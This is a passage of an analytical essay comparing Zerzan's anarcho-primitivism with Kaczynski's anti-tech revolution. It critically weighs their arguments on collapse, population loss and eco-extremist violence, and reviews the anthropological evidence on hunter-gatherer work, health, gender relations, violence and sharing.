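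The other half of Zerzan's case concerns what a revolution is for. He told Derrick Jensen, in *Enemy of the State* (1998), that anarchism was the attempt to end "all forms of domination", including patriarchy, racism and homophobia as well as the state and the corporation. In 2003 he answered Kaczynski's scolding by writing that "there needs always to be a fundamental criticism of any single-issue-ism". Someone who joins a revolt because she hates being ruled has little reason to follow leaders who regard her subjection as a side issue. David Watson, writing as Fulano, had made a similar point in 1996 when he contrasted Kaczynski, who had a single goal, with people who fight for "what we cherish of the world we know". Kaczynski had no good reply. When Jensen asked him how to stop revolutionary leaders from becoming dictators, he called this "probably the hardest question of all" and said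 that nobody could guarantee they wouldn't.

In 2021 Zerzan was still complaining to Ishkah that Kaczynski had "no interest in anything but modern technology". He recalled a *New Yorker* article from the 1990s that asked whether an opponent of modern technology wanted the Middle Ages back. Zerzan told Ishkah, "I don't want the middle ages, hell no," and said that Kaczynski "never answered that question". But Kaczynski had answered it in his reply to Zerzan's own article, where he accepted a pre-industrial civilization as the likely result and thought it a great improvement.

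### Whether industry would come back

Kaczynski argued that if a revolution destroyed industry, rebuilding it would take a very long time. In the manifesto he wrote that people would have to rebuild in stages, making simple tools before the tools that depend on them, and that without a modern belief in progress they might not bother. If industry did return after 500 or 1,000 years, the people of that time would have to deal with it (paragraphs 210 to 212). History gives his argument some support, since about ten thousand years passed between the first farms and the first factories. But the survivors of a collapse, unlike medieval farmers, would know that engines and antibiotics were possible. Ishkah expected them to pass down books and memories of industry's benefits.

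The estimate of centuries also assumes that the rebuilders get no outside help. Germany and Japan were in ruins in 1945 and were major industrial powers again within about twenty years, largely because skilled people survived and other industrial countries traded with them and lent them money. Kaczynski's collapse would therefore have to reach every industrial country. The philosopher Ole Martin Moen makes this a central objection in *The Unabomber's Ethics* (2019). He argues that unless every country shut down its industry together, some would keep their technology and gain an advantage over the rest, as Kaczynski's own theory predicts.

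Kaczynski answered, in passages of *Anti-Tech Revolution* that Moen quotes, that he expected an abrupt halt in the United States to disrupt the whole world economy, and the crisis to give revolutionaries in other nations "the opportunity that they need". Such a halt would certainly cause a worldwide depression. It is much harder to see why every government would then fall to people who wanted no industry, when each would have urgent reasons to get its power stations and food supplies working. Kaczynski had suggested in the manifesto that dictatorships might break down more readily because they are inefficient, and gave Cuba as an example. Cuba's economy did collapse in the early 1990s, but its government survived and kept what industry it could.

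Moen adds that to make the change permanent, the revolutionaries would have to destroy scientific knowledge everywhere, including in people's heads. *Anti-Tech Revolution* tells revolutionaries to choose an objective whose consequences are irreversible, so that society stays changed without further effort. That advice makes it hard for Kaczynski to reply that he never needed permanence, only a few centuries. Jacobi found a wider contradiction in the book, where one essay argues that nobody can steer the development of a society and a later one offers rules for steering a revolution.

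Kaczynski was right, though, about the comparison that started the argument. Wrecking an industrial economy is easier than stopping everyone on Earth from planting crops. He showed that his goal was more feasible than Zerzan's, but not that it could be achieved.

### How people would give up farming

Zerzan has never really answered the question about agriculture. When Ishkah asked how a worldwide change might come about, he said it was "kind of hard to answer" and that whether it would happen at all was an open question. He also told Ishkah that primitivists did not imagine a change "overnight", as though somebody could "push a button". He told VICE that he hopes people will tire of living through screens and relearn practical skills such as making stone tools and recognizing edible plants. He admitted that he was "pretty deficient" in these himself.

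Zerzan's case against civilization might persuade some people to live differently, but to end civilization it would have to persuade everyone, and then their descendants. Farming feeds many more people from the same land than foraging does, so if the people in a single valley went back to farming, they could soon outnumber their neighbours. Somebody could ban farming, but an organization able to enforce the ban across a continent would be a state. Kaczynski had raised the same difficulty about enforcing equality, and it is a stronger objection to enforcing a ban on farming.

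Zerzan's argument about causes also raises a problem for his own position. If a revolution fails unless it reaches the root of the trouble, and the root is symbolic culture, then ending farming would not be enough either, because people who still had numbers and calendars could invent it again. Zerzan told VICE that his criticism of language was the most speculative thing he had written, and he answered "Who knows" when asked whether people could ever give up speech.

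### The people who depend on industrial farming

More than eight billion people are alive today. There were about one billion in 1800, before industry had spread far, and by common estimates only a few million before farming. Kaczynski's goal of ending industry therefore implies the loss of most of humanity, and Zerzan's goal of ending all civilization implies the loss of nearly all of it, unless the population first declines slowly.

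Kaczynski faced this openly. He told Jensen in 1998 that a collapse would leave farms without fuel, spare parts, pesticides or artificial fertilizer, and cities without the trucks and trains that bring their food. People would starve, and they would fight over what remained. He rejected Jensen's wish to keep the loss of life to a minimum. Anyone who worried about saving lives, he argued, would try to prop the system up at the moment when a push might finish it. "The human race will have to pass through fire," he wrote, and he compared the result to the sudden crash of an animal population that has grown too large. In a 2009 letter that Fleming quotes, he said he would prefer a world with one-thousandth as many people, which at the time meant about seven million. (He saw overpopulation as a symptom of technology, though, and told revolutionaries to have as many children as they could.)

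Jensen agreed that humanity would have to pass through fire, but he warned that people who commit atrocities first convince themselves that they are doing good. Kaczynski called the letter "just great" and did not address the warning. Moen explains this by arguing that Kaczynski placed almost no value on what technology gives people. Average life expectancy has more than doubled since the late eighteenth century, yet Kaczynski wrote in his manifesto that primitive man can accept the risk of disease "stoically". Moen asks why people in industrial societies can't be stoical about their own troubles. A collapse would do little harm if a long and healthy life had little value, but Kaczynski never argued for that premise.

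Zerzan wants a transition, and he told VICE that if civilization crashed overnight "we'd all be in trouble". Ishkah suggested to him that people might stop having children. Even if every couple had only one child, the population would roughly halve each generation and take about ten generations, or 250 to 300 years, to fall from eight billion to eight million. People would need modern farms for about the first three generations, until the population returned to its 1800 level of one billion, and older kinds of farming for most of the rest. A gradual decline would spare people already alive, but Zerzan's followers would have to keep civilization going for about two centuries or more after deciding to abolish it.

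### The Mexican group

Individualists Tending to the Wild began attacking scientists in April 2011. In UnHerd's *Is anti-tech terrorism the wave of the future?* (2021), Fleming calls it the most prominent of the groups that Kaczynski inspired. He says it and its offshoots have claimed attacks in Mexico, Argentina, Brazil, Chile and Greece. Jacobi traces part of the theory behind Mexican eco-extremism to Kaczynski's Spanish associates, who worked openly, followed his recommendations almost exactly and could not control what others made of their writings.

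Zerzan told VICE in 2014 that the group was "real slavish to Ted Kaczynski". He said it had killed two people, and he objected when it dismissed an injured postal worker as a casualty of war. He had made the same objection to the Unabomber in 1995. By 2021 he was less sure the group existed at all and called it "kind of a farce", though he still condemned killing people at random. According to Ishkah, Kaczynski suggested the group was mostly a secret-service operation to discredit radicals. Ishkah also says some of the crimes the group claimed never happened.

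The group's history does not simply favour Zerzan. The group could take from Kaczynski a contempt for leftist morality, which removed one reason to spare people. But as Ishkah describes it, the group also wanted to return to hunter-gatherer life, which was Zerzan's goal and more than Kaczynski thought possible. Kaczynski's narrower aim at least limited who counted as an enemy. If the enemy is civilization, almost everyone alive takes part in it, so a group willing to kill can treat anyone as a target. Zerzan's concern with domination rules that out, but the group did not adopt that part of his thought.

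## How hunter-gatherers lived: Kaczynski's essay against anarcho-primitivism and the replies

Zerzan's case against civilization depends on life having been better before it. In *Future Primitive*, he wrote that before farming people had "leisure, intimacy with nature, sensual wisdom, sexual equality, and health". He credited this discovery mainly to two anthropologists, Richard Lee and Marshall Sahlins. Lee had studied Bushmen in the Kalahari Desert of southern Africa in the 1960s. Sahlins used Lee's early figures to argue that hunter-gatherers were "the original affluent society", because they wanted little and could get it with little effort.

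Between February 2003 and April 2004, Kaczynski wrote to Zerzan four times, asking for evidence to support the claim about sexual equality. Zerzan first sent photocopied pages, which he admitted were "obviously not definitive". He then sent the essay "Future Primitive" without its list of references, so Kaczynski could not trace its sources from prison. In May 2004, Zerzan refused to let him publish the letters. In *The Truth About Primitive Life*, Kaczynski (2008) gave his own version of the exchange and attacked Zerzan's picture of hunter-gatherer life claim by claim, with 313 footnotes.

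Kaczynski worked from books and photocopies that people mailed to him, and he trusted eyewitness accounts from before 1975. When Zerzan called his sources "out of date", Kaczynski answered that only earlier witnesses could have seen hunter-gatherers before the modern world disrupted them. That is a good reason to read those witnesses, but they had prejudices too, and Kaczynski noticed political bias in anthropology only when it came from the left. He called Carleton Coon's 1971 survey *The Hunting Peoples* excellent, though Coon had argued in an earlier book that some races became fully human later than others.

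### Hours of work

Sahlins wrote that the Bushmen of the Dobe area worked about 15 hours a week. Anarcho-primitivists restated this as two to four hours a day and applied it to hunter-gatherers in general. Kaczynski, who did not have Lee's books, cited a 1989 survey in which the anthropologist Elizabeth Cashdan reported that the same Bushmen worked more than 40 hours a week.

Both figures come from Lee. For four weeks in July and August 1964 he kept a diary of one camp and noted who went out for food. Adults went out on about two and a half days a week, for about six hours each time, which makes 15 hours. In his 1979 book, *The !Kung San*, Lee revised that figure slightly and added the work people did in camp:

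| Hours a week | Men | Women | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting food | 21.6 | 12.6 | 17.1 |
| Making and mending tools | 7.5 | 5.1 | 6.3 |
| Preparing food, fetching water and firewood, cleaning | 15.4 | 22.4 | 18.9 |
| Total | 44.5 | 40.1 | 42.3 |

The total still leaves out childcare, and Cashdan thought Lee might have visited at the time of year when the Bushmen worked least. Kaczynski added from his own experience that the chores Sahlins omitted are the unpleasant ones. He wrote that gathering a day's worth of black walnuts takes an hour or less, but cracking them and picking out the meat could take most of the day.

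Kaczynski was right about the 15 hours. But an office worker's forty hours don't include cooking or cleaning either, so the 42 hours should be compared with a job plus housework. Kaczynski recognized this. He recalled that shopping, laundry, tax forms and the dentist had filled his free time when he had a forty-hour job, and he thought some nomadic hunter-gatherers probably did have more leisure than employed Americans.

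His other examples are weaker. Gontran de Poncins, a French traveller who lived with Inuit in 1939 and 1940, wrote that they "toiled and moiled fifteen hours a day", though Kaczynski doubted that he meant every day. For the Siriono of Bolivia, Kaczynski cited the anthropologist Allan Holmberg, who wrote that men hunted every other day, from daybreak until late afternoon. At eleven hours a day, that is about 38 hours of hunting a week, and Kaczynski put the total with other work far above 40. Holmberg also estimated that the Siriono spent about half their waking time hunting and foraging, which Kaczynski took to mean roughly 56 hours a week, or far more than 60 with other work. But the Siriono also planted some crops, and they were in desperate trouble when Holmberg met them in the 1940s. Charles Mann, in *1491* (2005), describes them as survivors of epidemics that had killed most of their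 people some twenty years earlier. They are poor evidence for how hunter-gatherers normally lived, yet Kaczynski considered them purer hunter-gatherers than the Bushmen and used them throughout the essay.

Zerzan had pointed out that the remaining foragers live on land that farmers don't want, so their ancestors in richer country should have worked less. Kaczynski called this speculative but accepted it for the sake of argument. He reasoned that people who could live on three hours' work a day would have no need to move around, so they would settle, accumulate wealth and develop ranks, as the Indians of the Northwest Coast did. A foraging society with that much leisure would therefore probably not be equal. This is one of the best arguments in the essay, though it is weaker against the claim that foragers had moderate leisure than against the claim that they worked three hours a day.

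Kevin Tucker, an American primitivist who published the magazine *Species Traitor*, answered an earlier and shorter version of these charges in 2006. In *Ted K. Responds to Kevin Tucker* (2007), Kaczynski wrote that Tucker had argued that foragers did not "work", because nobody employed them, and had also said that some bands spent 20 to 30 hours a week on it and others twice that or more. Kaczynski replied that this meant 60 hours or more for some foragers, far above the primitivists' usual figure.

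More recent fieldwork gives Zerzan some support. In 2019 Mark Dyble and colleagues published observations of 359 Agta people in the Philippines, some of whom had taken up farming while others still mostly foraged. Women in the camps that farmed most had about half as much leisure as those in camps that only foraged. The study cannot show how people lived 20,000 years ago, but it compares foragers and farmers from the same population.

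Kaczynski, however, considered the number of hours irrelevant. He called leisure a modern concept and said primitivists who prized it were still serving the values of civilization. He admired the hunter-gatherer as "a free worker" who took no orders and could see what the work was for. This follows from his belief in the power process, since people who need effort to be content would gain little from a three-hour workday.

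### Health

Kaczynski said little about Zerzan's claim that foragers were healthy, except on childbirth. Zerzan had cited an author named De Vries to say that foragers gave birth without difficulty or pain. On the same page he cited Elizabeth Marshall Thomas, who lived among Bushmen in the 1950s and reported that women in labour might bite their hands until they bled, because custom forbade them to cry out.

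Zerzan's better evidence comes from skeletons. He cites Mark Cohen and George Armelagos, who found that people generally became shorter and sicker after they took up farming. Colette Berbesque and colleagues reported in 2014 that hunter-gatherers had also suffered less famine than farmers in comparable habitats. But Michael Gurven and Hillard Kaplan compared the available records in 2007 and found that only about 57 per cent of children born to hunter-gatherers lived to 15. Zerzan has good grounds for saying that early farmers were worse off than foragers, but the word "health" overstates how well off the foragers were.

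### The position of women

On women, Kaczynski went back to writers Zerzan had relied on and read the rest of what they said. Colin Turnbull, who lived with the Mbuti of the Congo forest, wrote that a woman was "in no way the social inferior of a man", but he reported in the same book that the Mbuti thought a certain amount of wife-beating good and expected the wife to fight back. Zerzan had also sent Kaczynski a page from a textbook by Nancy Bonvillain. She wrote that the Bushmen Lee studied upheld equality between the sexes, but also that men did about two-thirds of the talking in group discussions. She added that girls in their early teens had to marry much older men, and one woman remembered running away "again and again".

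Kaczynski's worst cases came from Australia. Citing the anthropologist A. P. Elkin and the museum curator Aldo Massola, he wrote that Aboriginal women had almost no say in whom they married. If a young wife ran away from an old husband, her people beat her with a club, and if she kept running away they might drive a spear into her thigh. Elkin added that women sometimes lived in terror of the sex men demanded at certain ceremonies. But Kaczynski also reported that Siriono men never beat their wives, and that Siriono women had as much food and sexual freedom as men. Poncins thought Inuit wives nearly always got what they wanted, but they could not refuse when their husbands lent them to other men.

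Drawing on the anthropologist Eleanor Leacock, Zerzan argued that neither sex could dominate the other in a foraging band, because women could gather food for themselves and the band depended on the cooperation of both sexes. This may well explain why foraging women had more freedom than the wives of many farmers. But a stronger man could still beat a woman who fed herself, and her relatives could still promise her to someone.

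Kaczynski admitted that contact with outsiders had changed nearly all the peoples he discussed. He argued that if we reject the reports on them for that reason, we know almost nothing about relations between the sexes in prehistory, and if we accept the reports, we have to accept a good deal of male dominance. He is right that neither choice supports the claim that all or most societies before farming had full equality. Tucker tried to exclude the Australians and the Inuit because they kept dogs or had contact with settled people. Kaczynski pointed out that the Mbuti and the Bushmen, whom primitivists liked to cite, had dogs too.

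Researchers have since argued over the narrower question of whether women hunted. Zerzan had named the Agta and the Tiwi of northern Australia as peoples whose women did. In *The Myth of Man the Hunter* (2023), Abigail Anderson and colleagues reported that women hunted in 50 (79 per cent) of the 63 foraging societies for which they found relevant descriptions. Zerzan praised the paper on his radio show that July. In a critique published the next year, Vivek Venkataraman and colleagues found coding errors and a sample biased toward societies where women hunt, and objected that the paper treated occasional hunting much like regular hunting. They agreed that women in many societies sometimes hunt, but held that men do most of the hunting. Zerzan was right that Agta women hunted, but he went too far in suggesting that the earliest foragers had little or no sexual division of labour. Neither paper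 shows whether women could refuse a husband.

### Violence

Zerzan quoted Lee's statement that the !Kung Bushmen "hate fighting". Lee had also collected accounts of 22 killings over about fifty years in a !Kung population of roughly 1,500. That is about 29 a year per 100,000 people, around three times the American rate in the 1970s. The !Kung may still have hated fighting, since fights could more easily end in death when every man owned poisoned arrows and there were no police or surgeons.

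Zerzan and Kaczynski described the Andaman Islanders of the Indian Ocean in opposite terms. Zerzan, following the anthropologist Lidio Cipriani, wrote that they had no aggression or violence. Kaczynski, following Coon, described Andaman raiders who surprised a camp, shot everyone who couldn't get away and carried off the uninjured children to adopt. His other examples of violence included Tasmanians who killed one another when one band failed to bring the shells it had promised in exchange for ochre. But he also noted that the Siriono almost never murdered one another, and that he had found no homicide other than infanticide in Turnbull's accounts of the Mbuti.

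Zerzan usually replies that the violence came with farming. In an undated reply to the reviewer Richard Tate, he said that if he seemed "selective" with his sources, it was because his critics pointed to cannibals and headhunters who already grew crops. He had told Jensen much the same. That may answer some critics, but not Kaczynski, who cited the Tasmanians, Andaman Islanders and Inuit, none of whom farmed.

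In 2013 Douglas Fry and Patrik Söderberg examined the question more systematically, counting 148 killings in accounts of 21 nomadic foraging societies. More than half had a single killer, and most grew out of personal quarrels, family disputes, accidents or executions within the group. Nearly half of the 148 came from one people, the Tiwi. Zerzan could fairly cite this as evidence that nomadic foragers seldom waged war, but not that they lived in peace. Evidence from prehistory is worse for him. In 2021 Isabelle Crevecoeur and colleagues re-examined 61 skeletons from Jebel Sahaba, a cemetery in Sudan more than 13,000 years old, and found injuries on 41, many of them from spears or arrows. Some of the injuries had healed before death, so there had been more than one attack. The people buried there did not yet farm, though a primitivist might answer that their use of a cemetery shows they had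 begun to settle down.

Kaczynski still did not condemn primitive life. He wrote that its violence was "relatively innocuous" beside modern war, in which soldiers die for politicians and civilians die in thousands. The comparison of scale is fair, but it does not lessen the harm that violence did to people in an Andaman camp.

### Sharing and the treatment of animals

Zerzan listed dozens of studies that described foragers as generous and equal. Kaczynski replied that much of the sharing followed strict rules, applied mainly to meat, and caused endless arguments. Mbuti women hid part of the catch under the leaves of their roofs. Lee himself wrote of "bitter wrangling" among Bushmen over badly divided meat. Tucker called such quarrels light-hearted, and Kaczynski answered by citing a Mbuti quarrel that had nearly led to bloodshed.

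In 1993 the anthropologist Nicolas Peterson argued that foragers often share because others ask and they find it hard to refuse, a practice he called demand sharing. People who can't easily refuse have a good reason to hide food, so the quarrels don't show that sharing was a sham. Kaczynski suggested that the quarrels were a sign of scarce food, but people with plenty of roots and nuts can still fight over meat. His conclusion was milder than his examples. He called the Siriono an extreme case and thought most primitive peoples kept "a reasonable balance" between selfishness and community. Poncins had described his Inuit hosts as "quasi-communist".

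On animals, Zerzan cited Turnbull's 1965 account of Mbuti hunters who killed without aggression and almost with regret. Kaczynski quoted Turnbull's account from a few years earlier of Mbuti laughing at a speared animal as it struggled and singeing the feathers off live birds. In the 1965 book Turnbull still described the birds, but he blamed the cruelty mostly on youths. Kaczynski suspected that Turnbull had begun to soften his portrayal of the Mbuti for modern readers. He also cited Poncins's descriptions of Inuit beating their dogs, and the recollection of Wooden Leg, a Cheyenne, that he had helped drive antelope over a cliff and club the injured. Kaczynski's immediate political aim was to get primitivists to give up their alliance with the animal-rights movement. His examples do show that people can revere animals and still be cruel to them, which is hard to reconcile with Zerzan's account.

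### Why people believed the picture

Kaczynski thought industrial society had invented a flattering "myth of progress", in which everyone lived in misery before industrialization. As people stopped believing it, he wrote, some adopted the opposite myth, of a past without work, disease or inequality. He thought believers in both myths judged primitive people by modern values. Anthropologists who had absorbed those values wanted to rebel against their own society, he argued, but could do so only by accusing it of failing to live up to its values. So they emphasized equality and cooperation among hunter-gatherers and left out practices such as forced marriage. His main example was William Haviland's textbook *Cultural Anthropology*, which quotes Elkin but omits what Elkin wrote about the treatment of Aboriginal women.

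Kaczynski also compared the primitivist story to the Bible's, in which farming is the Fall and the revolution is the Day of Judgment. Zerzan had already drawn part of this parallel, but he thought the legend of Eden expressed farmers' longing for the life their foraging ancestors had lost.

Haviland's omissions are real, but a writer's motive for believing something doesn't show that it is false. Kaczynski had a motive too, because he wanted to keep leftists out of his movement, and he acknowledged that he had emphasized the ugly examples. He was also less strict about claims he liked. He wrote that nomadic hunter-gatherers were relatively free of depression, anxiety and chronic stress, and more satisfied with their lives than modern people are. This part of primitive life mattered most to his theory, but he offered no figures for it. He based his view that boredom is mostly a product of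 civilization largely on his years in Montana, and admitted he couldn't prove it.

Even so, Kaczynski ended by agreeing with the primitivists that civilization had been "a great disaster" and industry a greater one. In his 2007 reply to Tucker, he wrote that the world would be far better off if people had remained hunter-gatherers. He objected to turning admiration for them into "a kook cult".

### Zerzan's accusation and Allen's defence

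When VICE asked Zerzan about the essay in 2014, he granted that an "idealized and romantic" picture of prehistory helps nobody. But he accused Kaczynski of "fiddling with the sources" and said this was why they were no longer on friendly terms. As an example, he said Kaczynski had claimed that primitive societies routinely suppressed gay people, and had quoted a source to show that gay sex was forbidden. According to Zerzan, the full passage said that all sex was forbidden during a ritual lasting a few days.

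That description of the essay is unfair. Kaczynski wrote only that homophobia "wasn't unknown" among hunter-gatherers. He cited Thomas as saying that the Bushmen she knew did not permit homosexuality, and warned that this might not be true of other Bushmen. He also quoted Turnbull, who said the Mbuti mentioned homosexuality only as a grave insult, which has nothing to do with a ritual. Kaczynski may still have misread Thomas, since he had only photocopies of some pages of her book. If he did, he made an error in one sentence of a long essay. Zerzan called it a lie, and in the interview he did not address the evidence about working hours, forced marriage or killing.

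Darren Allen (2023) gave a fuller answer in *The Truth About The Truth About Primitive Life*. Allen, who shares much of the primitivist outlook but dislikes Zerzan's politics, agreed that most anarcho-primitivists ignore the unpleasant side of hunter-gatherer life. But he thought Kaczynski had examined too few societies and had judged hunter-gatherers' work by his own experience of doing it alone. He also objected to counting childcare as a chore, arguing that raising children in a band is different from raising them today. He thought Kaczynski spent much of the essay celebrating the life he had set out to debunk, especially when describing free and purposeful work. Allen concluded that Kaczynski opposed "not anarcho-primitivism, but anarcho-primitivists".

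Allen is right about the praise, and the point about working alone is good, because a band can divide the work on firewood, hides and nuts. He is much less careful about evidence. He says the archaeological record shows that "primal folk never went to war", which is hard to reconcile with the skeletons at Jebel Sahaba. He supposes that happy and equal societies were more common the further back one goes, because less civilization always means more freedom and peace, but that is the claim in dispute. He doesn't expect anyone to return to that life. He predicts a future of small-scale growing and roughly medieval technology, which is close to the pre-industrial world that Kaczynski had told Zerzan to settle for.
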